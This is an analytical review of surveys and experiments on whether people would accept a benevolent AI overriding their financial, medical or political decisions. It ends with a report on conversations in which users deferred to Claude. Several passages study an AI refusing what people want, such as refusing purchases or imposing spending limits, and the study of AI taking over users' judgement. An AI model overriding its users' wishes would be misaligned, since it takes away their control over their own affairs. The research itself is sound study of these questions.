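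The aversion disappeared when participants could earn money by choosing well. In the fourth experiment, 705 people saw past share prices and chose whether a neural network or a group of 11 people who had done best in an earlier test would forecast the next ones. Those who picked the more accurate forecaster doubled their pay. Fifty-two per cent chose the network, which is not significantly different from half.

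In the fifth experiment, Niszczota and Kaszás told 743 people that the humans and the network had performed about equally well, and 57 per cent chose the humans. The researchers infer that many participants in the fourth experiment had expected the network to do better, and that aversion to it returned once people were told it had no advantage. That is plausible, but the fifth experiment also offered no bonus for choosing the better forecaster, which may explain part of the change.

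Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, found no algorithm aversion when young adults could tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an algorithm. Participants cared about returns but had no strong preference between the two. Unlike people in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, they didn't lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after a mistake. Merkle (2020), in *Robo-advice and the future of delegated investment*, suggests this may be because investors see finance as a quantitative field that suits algorithms.

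### Most people keep their own decisions

People may prefer an algorithm to a human manager and still prefer their own judgement to both. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén et al., 2020) tested this with 550 working Swedes, invited at random by the national statistics office. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 kronor between investments whose payouts depended on a coin toss. They could then replace all their decisions with someone else's. One decision, picked at random, determined what they earned. Payments averaged 239 kronor, or less than $30.

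The researchers randomly assigned each participant one kind of manager they could delegate to. Seventeen per cent delegated to a finance professional who received a flat fee, 26 per cent to a professional who would earn the same as the client, and 38 per cent to an algorithm. Even so, 62 per cent of the people who could use the algorithm kept their own decisions. More might have delegated if they had been given the option before they had done the work.

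People who delegated to the algorithm also still chose their own risk level, from 1 to 4, and the algorithm then aimed for the highest expected profit at that level. A strongly paternalistic AI would also override their goals by deciding how much risk was good for them.

These experiments got different results mainly because they offered people different choices. Niszczota and Kaszás found the strongest aversion when they asked what an algorithm should be allowed to do, and none when they asked people to bet on who would forecast better. In the Swedish experiment, people could also rely on themselves, and most did.

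The Swedish participants also couldn't lose any of their 100 kronor, whereas savers can lose part of a pension. *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (Bizer and Filiz, 2024) found that when people risked a loss, they were less willing to use an algorithm that was demonstrably better than a human expert. Fewer people might therefore delegate decisions about their actual savings.

People may like an AI's advice more than their choice of adviser suggests. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three experiments with 1,176 participants, who had money at stake and received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a finance professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose an adviser beforehand, most chose the professional. Merkle attributes this to uncertainty about what AI can do, which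 disappears once people see its recommendations. Participants could still ignore the recommendations, so the experiments show that people valued AI as an adviser, not that they accepted its authority.

Outside the laboratory, people have been slow to let algorithms manage their money. In a survey of 2,061 German adults in late 2019, which Merkle describes in the 2020 article, only 2 per cent had invested with a robo-adviser, an online service that builds a portfolio by algorithm. Most people saw algorithms as an aid to human managers, not a competitor. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the low uptake partly reflects how few people knew about robo-advisers. But even customers tended to use the service alongside their other investments and were reluctant to let it manage all their wealth, whereas benevolent AI paternalism would cover all of a person's finances.

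### When investors cannot overrule the algorithm

*Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) examines a situation closer to override. In the summer of 2020, 409 people, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three invented stocks for three weeks, up to three times a day. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose whether to use the algorithm in the third. Their pay depended on the value of their portfolio at the end of one randomly chosen week and averaged €17.80, including €5 for taking part.

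The algorithms were meant to counter the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell stocks that have risen and keep stocks that have fallen. This tendency was costly in the experiment because a stock that had just risen was likely to rise again. One algorithm usually bought stocks that had risen and sold those that had fallen, while the other made no trades. Both took over every second trading round, and only some participants could overrule them.

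The table shows how well people traded with each algorithm in the first week, from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and how many chose that algorithm for the third week. People who traded alone in the first week scored 0.02.

| Algorithm | Can people overrule it? | Quality of trading | Chose it for the third week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no trades | No | 0.13 | 27% |
| Makes no trades | Yes | 0.17 | 37% |
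| Trades actively | No | 0.55 | 40% |
| Trades actively | Yes | 0.32 | 43% |

Most participants rejected the algorithm whether or not they could overrule it. Across the two algorithms, 40 per cent chose the algorithm when they could overrule it and 33 per cent when they couldn't. This gap could be due to chance, although Gaudeul and Giannetti's own analysis found a clear preference for control among people who had used the algorithm most recently. The gap is also much smaller than the one Dietvorst and colleagues found when they let people adjust a model's forecasts.

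Letting participants overrule the active algorithm made it slightly more popular but much less useful. Those who could overrule it in the first week reversed 22 per cent of its decisions and traded far worse than people who couldn't interfere. People did better with less freedom, which is the practical case for paternalism, but few of them drew that conclusion themselves.

One of the four algorithms made no trades and allowed no objection. Like a spending limit, it protected people only by stopping them from acting. It was the least popular, and 27 per cent chose it. In the week they traded alone, 55 per cent of all participants showed the disposition effect, which means far more people would have benefited from this restriction than wanted it.

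But the benefits were hard to notice. Each stock was in either a good phase, with a 70 per cent chance of rising in each round, or a bad phase, with a 30 per cent chance. Each phase had an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next round. A stock in a good phase therefore had a 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent chance of rising in the next round. Someone who held it after it rose and sold it after it fell would be right 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38 = 54.8 per cent of the time, and the result is the same for a bad phase. Doing nothing was right 50 per cent of the time.

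The advantage was so small that a week of good or bad luck could easily hide which strategy was better, but people still relied on their recent results. Among the quarter who had been least successful on their own, 46 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 31 per cent of the most successful quarter. An AI that managed a whole country's savings could have a similar problem. It might make people much richer over 40 years, even if none of them could tell from a particular year's results that it was helping.

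Studies in Pisa and Sweden differ on whether the people who most need help accept it. In Pisa, 32 per cent of the quarter of traders with the strongest disposition effect chose the algorithm, compared with 41 per cent of the quarter with the weakest. In Sweden, people who made worse investment decisions were more likely to delegate to the algorithm, possibly because they had not seen it at work, while the most biased traders in Pisa had watched it do the opposite of what they would have done.

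Even the strictest version in Pisa was not paternalistic, because people had agreed to take part and those who used the algorithm in the third week had chosen it.

### AI agents that spend without asking

Banks and payment companies are developing AI agents, which can take actions such as moving money or buying goods. In December 2025, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing to test agents with retail customers in Britain, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). An agent might move idle cash into a higher-interest account, or adjust a portfolio when markets fall.

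Surveys find that people are more willing to let an AI agent look for products than pay for them. In a survey of American consumers by the payments company Visa, reported in Chain Store Age's *Visa*, 58 per cent were comfortable with AI comparing prices, 38 per cent with AI completing a purchase, and 27 per cent with AI spending money without limits. Sixty per cent would not let AI spend any amount without their approval.

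The 27 per cent figure is probably too high to take literally. If 60 per cent would allow no spending without approval, at most 40 per cent would allow some. More than two thirds of that group would then have to be comfortable with no limit, although most people limit even their own children's spending. People may need less conviction to say they are comfortable with an idea than to say what they would permit.

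The figure was much lower in a survey by the consulting firm Accenture that covered permission. According to Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases*, 32 per cent would let an agent choose a purchase within set limits if they could approve it before paying. Only 9 per cent, less than a third as many, would let it complete purchases without their final approval.

Enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to make people much more willing to give it control. In a survey by the payments firm NMI, which The Paypers reported, 48 per cent of both millennials and Generation Z were excited about AI shopping agents, but only 14 per cent of millennials and 13 per cent of Generation Z would give AI full control over a purchase. Openness is somewhat higher in *The Mills Review*, a review of AI in retail finance by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. *The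 Mills Review* reports that one in five adults are already open to AI making decisions, and that adoption of AI finance agents will depend on trust, control and access.

People also want a way to stop an agent. Seventy per cent of NMI's respondents said it was important to be able to review or overrule an AI's decision before a purchase. Another payments firm, Aevi, surveyed more than 3,000 adults and found that 54 per cent worried they would be unable to stop or override AI decisions, FF News reported. Nearly 30 per cent of Canadians wanted an emergency "panic button", according to Visa's *The rise of agentic AI*.

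Companies that sell payment services commissioned several of these surveys and have an interest in showing demand for agents or security products. The answers also don't show why people want control. Someone may want a panic button because they fear hackers, expect the AI to buy the wrong size of shoes, or object to a machine deciding for them. Only the last concern would apply to a benevolent and competent AI.

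Even an agent with full control over purchases is normally supposed to carry out its user's wishes. It becomes paternalistic only if it refuses to buy something the user wants, or moves their holiday money into a pension against their instructions. If only about one person in ten would let an agent buy what they want without checking with them first, support for one that could refuse is unlikely to be high. A few people might still prefer an agent that could refuse, because they trust an AI with money more than they trust themselves.

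### Blocked payments, gambling limits and refused loans

Automated systems already stop people from doing what they want with money. Banks use them to hold payments that look like scams, gambling companies to enforce limits, and lenders to reject applications. These decisions differ in whom they protect and whether the customer can overrule them.

| Decision | Who is protected | Can the customer insist? |
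|---|---|---|
| A bank holds a payment as a suspected scam | The customer, and the bank if it would have to refund the loss | Often, by confirming the payment, but the bank may still refuse |
| A customer turns on a gambling block on their own card | The customer | Yes, usually after a waiting period |
| A gambling company or the law imposes a loss limit | The customer and their family | Not with that company, though they may be able to gamble elsewhere |
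| A lender's model refuses a loan | Mainly the lender | No, but they can apply elsewhere and may have a right to human review |

Credit refusals are the weakest evidence about paternalism, because a lender that turns down a risky applicant is protecting its own money. Rules against irresponsible lending also protect borrowers from debts they can't repay. A refusal would be purely paternalistic if, for example, an AI denied a couple a loan for an expensive wedding they could afford, because it predicted that they would regret the expense.

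Surveys on credit measure whether people want AI to replace a loan officer. Only a minority of respondents in each of the IE University and Rutgers surveys wanted this. Many of Bambauer and Risch's participants preferred an algorithm for its speed and accuracy, but applicants with that preference may not want it to judge what is good for them.

Gambling limits are closer to paternalism, unless customers set the limits themselves. Many British banks let customers block gambling payments on their cards and make them wait before removing the block. Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, imposes a monthly cap on each customer's losses. A cap like this restricts people who understand the odds and still want to play, and it needs no AI. An AI could set a different limit for each customer by predicting when gambling would start to harm them. That might restrict fewer people, but each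 of them would have to accept a judgement about their own life rather than a rule that applies to everyone.

Strong public support for such limits would not show that gamblers accept them. Pollsters would need to report the answers of regular gamblers separately.

### Why stopping fraud is not the best test

Blocking scams is probably the most popular way for a bank to interfere with its customers' payments, but its popularity is little evidence that people accept paternalism more broadly. A customer who sends £5,000 to a thief posing as their builder wants to pay the builder, so the bank shares the customer's aim and is only correcting a factual mistake. This is soft paternalism, like Mill's example of stopping someone from crossing a bridge they don't know is unsafe, and most victims would be grateful afterwards.

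Whether a bank should block a payment is harder to judge when the customer insists on making it. Scammers often coach their victims to ignore warnings and tell the bank that a payment is genuine, so a block that anyone can lift by confirming the payment will miss some of the people who most need it. A bank that still refuses overrides the customer's stated wish, though this is consistent with their aim of keeping their money from thieves. The bank may also be protecting its own money, since British banks must refund most victims of scams that use domestic bank transfers.

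Mistaken blocks are more informative. Suppose a bank's AI holds 100 payments, of which 20 are scams. The other 80 are genuine, and the customers making them have to wait, explain themselves or give up. If 60 of those 80 customers still thought the bank should have this power, that would show they accept some interference in return for protection. But many of them might accept a short delay to protect themselves from future scams and still object to letting the bank refuse a payment it knew was genuine.

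Stronger evidence of support for hard paternalism would come from people who understood the risks, wanted to go ahead, and accepted that an AI could stop them. In a vignette experiment, participants could imagine transferring £2,000 from their own account, either to a fraudster or to a real company selling a highly speculative investment that they had read about and still wanted. The bank's AI would refuse the transfer in both versions. If 85 per cent accepted the refusal in the first version and 30 per cent in the second, only the second figure would be evidence of support for hard paternalism.

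Evidence from real behaviour would be more convincing still. Researchers could study what customers do when their bank introduces a spending limit that they did not ask for and cannot lift. Customers who moved their money would clearly be rejecting the limit. A decision to stay would be harder to interpret, because many people stay with a bank they don't much like, and the FCA's review lists low switching among the long-standing weaknesses of retail finance.

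## Do people still object when the AI is said to decide better?

A customer who resents a spending limit set by a bank's AI may think that the AI has misjudged their finances, or that their spending is none of its business. The first complaint is a competence objection, which should no longer apply once someone shows that AI decides better than people do. The second is a standing objection, that AI has no right to decide for people, however good its decisions are.

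Most polls can't distinguish principled opposition to AI decisions from opposition based on expected results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey about military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition by asking whether people agreed with three statements, including that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Someone could agree with that because they think such machines have no right to kill, or because they expect the machines to kill the wrong people. The researchers acknowledge that studying opposition based on expected results would have required questions that varied how well the weapons performed.

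### Jobs that people would give to a better AI

Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or ten per person, according to the abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Participants rated each occupation first with current AI in mind, and then imagining an AI that did the job better than people and at a lower cost. The share of occupations in which the public supported automation rose from 30 to 58 per cent.

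Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but their figures support a weaker claim. At first, 70 per cent of occupations lacked majority support for automation. When AI was said to do the work better and at lower cost, 28 per cent of all occupations gained a majority, or 40 per cent of those that had lacked one. Opposition may also have softened in the rest without producing a majority for automation. The lower cost, rather than the better work, may explain some of the change.

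The promise of a better AI made no difference to people's views on using AI as clergy, childcare workers or therapists. These jobs depend on a personal relationship, and a paternalistic AI that judged what was good for someone would arguably have more in common with a therapist than with a data entry clerk. But therapists usually only advise, so the survey doesn't show how people would react to an AI that could impose its decisions.

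*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* examines Americans' views on AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most people did not oppose these uses, but most of those who did said they would still be opposed if AI proved beneficial. The researchers call this "consequence insensitivity" and treat it as a mark of moral conviction (Marginal Revolution, *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A majority of opponents can still be a minority of the public. If 40 per cent of people opposed a use of AI and 60 per cent of them would not change their minds, that group would be 24 per cent of the population.

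People seem much more flexible when asked what would change their minds. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants said whether developers should build AI for various jobs, why, and what would make them switch sides. They hardly ever answered that nothing would. The researchers also separated reasons based on costs and benefits from reasons based on rules, such as the view that human interaction is simply better. Rule-based reasons were most common for an AI primary school teacher, where they made up only 30 per cent of reasons.

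The two sets of answers probably differ because the questions were different. People asked to name a condition will usually find one, while people asked whether good results would change their minds may not want to look unprincipled. Some conditions also limit the AI's authority rather than set a standard for its performance. One participant would accept an AI that interviewed people applying for government benefits if it only read and screened applications, but still objected to it making the decisions.

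### The ninth Global Dialogue

In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked people about both objections in its ninth Global Dialogue, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. The table shows the main results.

| View | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions on my behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| I would most like an AI to make community decisions for me | 3.7% |
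| I would most like a human to make community decisions for me | 8.4% |
| I would most like an AI to help me understand the issues while I decide | 49.7% |
| I would be comfortable with an AI representing my arguments | 26.6% |
| I would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in my place | 9.5% |
| Even if AI is more accurate than humans, it should never decide the rules everyone lives under | 65.8% |
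| Even if AI is more accurate than humans, it should never set a criminal sentence | 70.6% |

The share who thought AI could decide better than their representatives was almost the same as in the project's 2025 surveys. Even if everyone who wanted an AI to make community decisions belonged to this group, they would make up about a tenth of it (3.7% out of 36.6%). At least about nine in ten of the group therefore preferred some other arrangement.

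This isn't necessarily inconsistent. The question about representatives compared AI with politicians, whereas the question about community decisions also let people choose to decide for themselves. Few wanted a human to decide for them either. Of the 12.1 per cent who wanted somebody or something else to decide, 31 per cent chose the AI (3.7 / 12.1), not far below the 36.6 per cent who thought it could do better than politicians. That group is only about 120 people, but the result suggests that most participants objected to anyone deciding for them, not to AI in particular.

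Respondents were open to AI as a helper. For deciding how to spend local taxes, 47.8 per cent wanted assistance from AI and 28.0 per cent from humans. AI was also the more common choice for local services, everyday administration and rules for online content. Feeling powerless didn't make people want to hand over decisions either. Nearly half said that one of the main barriers to having a say in their community was that their view would not change anything, but 77.2 per cent would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household.

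The last two rows of the table are the most direct evidence on the standing objection, because CIP asked participants to assume that AI was more accurate. Two thirds still ruled out AI that makes rules for everyone. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group endorsed the explanation that humans should make the decision because it affects them. No improvement in an AI's judgement would answer that objection. Taken literally, though, it would also count against human judges, because the sentences they hand down affect other people.

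"More accurate" also describes a good law poorly, because accuracy helps more in predicting a law's effects than in choosing its aims. Some participants may have accepted that the AI was accurate and still expected it to make bad rules. CIP did not ask a separate group the same question without the assumption, so nobody can tell how many people changed their answer because of it. The 34.2 per cent who did not say "never" may include people who would allow AI to make rules only in rare cases.

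CIP says that the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll. As in earlier rounds, participants came from Prolific. They were mostly urban and at ease with technology, and 67 per cent were under 35. Younger people are generally more open to AI in government, so a sample that matched the world's adults would probably contain even fewer people who want AI to decide for them. According to CIP's *Democracy and AI*, participants in these dialogues answer after seeing trade-offs and other people's disagreements. This may make their opinions more considered than those in an ordinary poll, but the organisers' choice of trade-offs could also influence those opinions.

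### Machines that make the right moral decision

Psychologists have tested people's objection to AI making decisions by telling them how an AI's decision turned out. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with participants from the United States and Canada, recruited on Mechanical Turk. In the first six, a random half of the participants read about a human making a decision and the other half read about a machine making it. They then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to decide.

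| Decision | Human | Machine | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and death decisions while driving, result unknown | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole, result unknown | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The surgery could cure a child who would otherwise probably be paralysed, but it had a 5 per cent chance of killing the child, and nobody could reach the parents. Both the doctor and the machine were rated higher when the surgery succeeded, but the machine still scored lower than the doctor. The machine's rating when the surgery succeeded was about the same as the doctor's when the child died. This comparison is rough because the two outcomes were tested in separate studies with slightly different descriptions.

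The remaining two of the six studies were about a drone strike on a suspected terrorist. In one, the missile missed him and killed four children. In the other, some participants read that version and others read that the strike killed him and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. The gap between an officer and a machine was at least as wide as it was for surgery, and it was not detectably narrower among participants who read about the successful strike.

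Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to people seeing machines as less able than humans to think and feel. In the parole study, participants rated a computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency (the capacity to think and plan) and 1.20 for experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear), compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the gap in acceptability between human and machine shrank in every study where they tested this, and in several it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

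That adjustment can't prove that perceived mind causes the aversion, since people who dislike the decision may also be less willing to see a mind in the machine. The researchers therefore tried to change how people saw the machine. One group heard it describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while another heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The emotional machine was not detectably more acceptable (2.43 versus 2.29). But participants rated even that machine only 1.95 for experience, so most evidently didn't believe it had feelings. In a study of a human officer, describing the officer as less able to think or feel also lowered acceptance, which suggests that people apply similar standards to humans.

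People were more willing to let the machine advise than decide. When 100 participants chose who should decide on the surgery, 4 chose the machine, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with the machine's advice.

None of these results rules out the competence objection, because a machine that saved one child by luck might still have a worse record than the doctor. In the last study, Bigman and Gray therefore told participants the success rates. When the doctor and the machine both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of participants chose the machine. When the machine succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 75 per cent, 72 per cent chose the machine.

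The share choosing the doctor fell from 93 to 28 per cent once the machine was clearly better, so about 70 per cent of the opposition disappeared (65 of 93 percentage points). This is the clearest estimate of how much of the opposition depends on competence. The 28 per cent who still chose the doctor accepted a failure rate of 25 per cent instead of 5. They may have objected to the machine however well it performed, or they may not have believed the figures.

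But the advantage disappeared when each participant judged only one decision-maker. Another 409 people were told that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. Each then read about either a doctor or a machine, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 per cent. The higher rate made no detectable difference to how acceptable people found the doctor or the machine. Perhaps 95 per cent is hard to appreciate without a direct comparison. People may also think it is wrong for a machine to make the decision, but still choose it when the alternative is a much greater chance that a child dies. An election in which an AI competed with politicians would be more like choosing between the doctor and the machine, whereas someone living under an AI's decisions would have nothing to compare them with.

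Bigman and Gray's participants judged decisions about other people. In the surgery story, the patient was a child and no parent had refused the operation, so the machine replaced a doctor without overriding anyone's wishes. The parole and drone decisions mainly protected the public. The aversion might well be stronger if the patient were an adult who had refused surgery, but these studies didn't test that.

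Attitudes also depend on whether an AI makes a moral decision or only enforces one. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) includes a study of 302 people, who were more favourable to AI that checks whether people follow moral rules than to AI that makes moral decisions (Cohen's d of about 0.34). Thirty-five per cent of those who considered rule checking mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those who considered moral decisions. More than half of the people in the moral decisions group thought that each moral situation is unique and needs a human. An AI that enforced a gambling limit chosen by parliament might therefore meet less resistance than one that chose the same limit itself.

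### What people pay to keep control

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, the economists Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value making their own decisions, apart from the money that control brings. Participants could either run a project themselves or hand it to another participant. Whoever ran it chose how much effort to put in, which cost money but made success more likely. Participants stated the minimum effort the other person would have to put in for them to hand over the project. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to them.

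Later, the same participants put a value on two lotteries. One had the same chances and payouts as keeping the project, and the other had the same as handing it over at the level they had stated. The lotteries involved no decisions, so participants who cared only about money would have valued both equally. On average they valued the lottery that matched handing over the project about 17 per cent more, which means they had been demanding extra money to give up control. Part of the reason may have been that they liked having power over someone else, since whoever ran the project also affected the other person's earnings.

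In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a simpler test in which nobody had power over anyone else. Participants looked briefly at quiz questions and estimated how likely they and an anonymous partner were to answer them correctly. They then repeatedly chose whether a $20 prize would depend on their own answer to one question or on their partner's answer to another. Based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time if they had cared only about money, but they actually did so 64.9 per cent of the time.

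Suppose a participant thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of answering her question and her partner has a 46 per cent chance of answering his. The two bets are worth, on average:

- her own answer: 0.40 × $20 = $8.00
- her partner's answer: 0.46 × $20 = $9.20

If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up $1.20 to keep control. That is just above the average price of control that Owens and colleagues (2012) estimated in an earlier version of the paper, which was $0.62 to $1.19. The lower figure counts people as paying nothing unless they knowingly chose a worse bet. The bets that participants chose earned about $8 on average, so the price was 8 to 15 per cent of their earnings.

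Participants varied widely around this average. By the stricter method, 45 of the 69 with consistent choices paid nothing to rely on themselves, six would have paid to avoid it, and the other 18 gave up $3.02 on average. Hardly anyone bet on themselves when they thought their partner's chance was more than 20 percentage points higher, which would have cost over $4. That fits the surgery study, in which a 20-point advantage was enough for most people to choose the machine.

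These experiments suggest that people want to keep control, but that most might give it up to a much better AI, at least when only small sums are at stake. But participants were choosing whose answer would earn them money, and their partner had the same interest in a correct answer. Nobody decided what was good for the participants, and people may care far more about being able to refuse an operation than about answering a logic puzzle themselves.

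### Wanting a say or wanting a result

People may also want a say mainly because it helps them get what they want. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment on this question, published by Engel, Mittone and others in 2024. Participants earned a fixed income from a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. The researchers chose the organisations so that most participants would like some and dislike others.

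By default, a random draw decided which organisation received the money. Participants could pay a small part of their income to replace the draw with a vote. In one version the most popular organisation got everything, in another the top three shared the money, and in a third each organisation received a share that grew with its votes. Participants were willing to pay more for the vote, and paid their tax more honestly, in versions that gave each of them more influence.

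The researchers concluded that participants had mostly used their say as a means to a good result, so the finding is weaker support for input legitimacy than it looks. They had asked participants which organisations they expected others to choose. Most correctly expected others to favour organisations that they themselves found acceptable, so a vote was a good way to keep the money from going to a cause they disliked.

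If this is true in politics, the standing objection may be weaker than it seems, and people who got the results they wanted from an AI might not miss their vote. However, the experiment compared a vote with a random draw. A better test of benevolent AI would compare a vote with an AI that had learned participants' preferences and sent the money to organisations they liked. If participants then stopped paying for a vote, it would show that they had only wanted the result.

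A paternalistic AI would sometimes refuse people what they want, so even those who value having a say only as a way to get their way would have a strong reason to demand one. Good results could replace a say only if people cared more about their long-term welfare than their present wishes and trusted the AI to judge that welfare.

### Do people believe in the better AI?

Telling people to assume that an AI decides better doesn't make them believe it. A participant who thinks that AI makes things up may still answer on that basis. Their refusal would then look like an objection that remains even if the AI decides better, when it was about competence. Others may believe the AI is accurate but distrust the company that runs it.

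Much of the opposition in the ninth Global Dialogue could come from participants who didn't believe that AI was more accurate. Suppose half the participants didn't believe it, and all of them said AI should never make the rules. They would account for 50 points of the 65.8 per cent who gave that answer. The other 15.8 points would come from the half who accepted the assumption, so 32 per cent of that half (15.8 / 50), rather than two thirds, would object to AI they believed was more accurate. CIP's published results don't include a measure of how many participants disbelieved the assumption.

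Beliefs about AI can be slow to change. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants worked with an AI of either high or low accuracy and could depart from its judgements. Those with the less accurate AI agreed only slightly more strongly that AI performs worse than the average human (averages of 6.67 and 6.06, d = 0.31). If real differences in accuracy change beliefs this little, a sentence in a questionnaire saying that the AI decides better may change them even less. Bigman and Gray excluded participants who couldn't say who had made the decision or how it turned out, but such checks show only that people read the story, not that they believed it.

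Owens and colleagues avoided the problem in their betting experiment by using each participant's own estimates instead of telling participants who was better. They found a fairly modest wish for control. In the surgery choice, most people switched to the better machine, which suggests that many accept a stated success rate when it is concrete and they can compare it with another. The two results make it unlikely that everyone who refuses a better AI does so on principle, although neither involved rules for a whole society.

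A study could directly measure whether people believe that the AI decides better. All participants would read that an AI makes better decisions than patients and doctors about medical treatment, for example. A random half would also see the results of 100 past cases, confirmed by an independent audit. Everyone would then estimate how many of the next 100 cases the AI and the humans would each get right, with a prize for accuracy, and answer whether the AI should have the final say.

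Suppose the audit raised the share who thought the AI was better from 40 to 70 per cent, and the share who would give it the final say from 10 to 16 per cent. Belief would have risen by 30 percentage points and acceptance by 6. If the audit affected acceptance only by changing beliefs, then about one in five of the people it convinced (6 / 30) also dropped their opposition. Most of the others would still object despite believing the AI was better. Comparing believers with doubters would not reliably measure this effect, because people who already like AI are probably more likely both to believe in it and to accept its authority.

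The researchers would also need a group that read about a human expert with the same record and power as the AI, to distinguish opposition to AI from opposition to being overruled by anyone.

*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that people overstate their own chance of success by 18 per cent because they like to bet on themselves. A patient who really believes they would make 50 correct decisions out of 100 might therefore report 59. If the AI had made 55 correct decisions, the patient would appear to doubt that it was better when they only wanted to stay in control. Asking participants to compare the AI with a similar patient instead of themselves would reduce this problem, but researchers would still need to ask separately whether participants would let the AI overrule their own choice.

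## Are people becoming more willing to hand decisions to AI?

Most people tell researchers that they want the final say over AI. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about problems they might once have taken to a friend or a doctor. If they get used to following a chatbot's suggestions, they could come to accept its authority without deciding to, and polls would be a poor guide to what they will tolerate.

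### Following a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 British adults by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies.

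The 16-point difference between the groups is more informative than the headline figure, because some people in both groups probably said they had followed the advice to please the researchers, or would have done the same thing anyway.

Participants don't seem to have been more careful when more was at stake. Over 60 per cent followed even the advice that was automatically rated most consequential, hardest to reverse and most time-consuming. Among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent followed the advice. However, most of the problems were fairly minor, and the researchers didn't vary the stakes at random.

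In the London survey of patients waiting for scans, only 23 per cent would trust a computer to make medical decisions. In the trial, 73 per cent of the people who discussed their health followed the chatbot's advice. Because the London question was about decisions and the trial was about advice, the difference between these figures may not show that people rely on AI more than their stated opinions suggest.

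Following the advice didn't clearly improve people's lives. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than the control group, and by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. People who had followed the advice did report greater well-being than those who hadn't. But this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it may only show that motivated people both act on suggestions and feel better. If people follow an AI's advice whether or not they benefit, their compliance isn't evidence that the advice is good for them.

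Luettgau and colleagues say they saw no sign of algorithm aversion. However, nobody in their trial received human advice, so it can't show whether people would have followed a human adviser more. People also don't follow AI blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

### Asking Claude what to do

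The trial lasted one conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people who had not been recruited for a study had with Claude during a week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. To protect privacy, Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale. In a check, over 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of human ratings.

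Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. At the extreme, some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others asked it to write messages to a romantic interest, apparently sent them word for word, and came back to ask what to write next.

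Among conversations that users chose to rate, the moderate and severe cases received more approval than average. But approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by expressing regret. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition. Such signs appeared in only 0.018 per cent of the December conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, but most people who regret following a chatbot's advice probably don't tell it.

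AI trained on users' immediate approval could learn to take over more of their decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Its scores did not clearly encourage or discourage such behaviour.

The share of moderate and severe cases also grew between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. It rose sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10 per cent. Users were discussing more personal matters, but the share also rose within those topics. The cause is unclear. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

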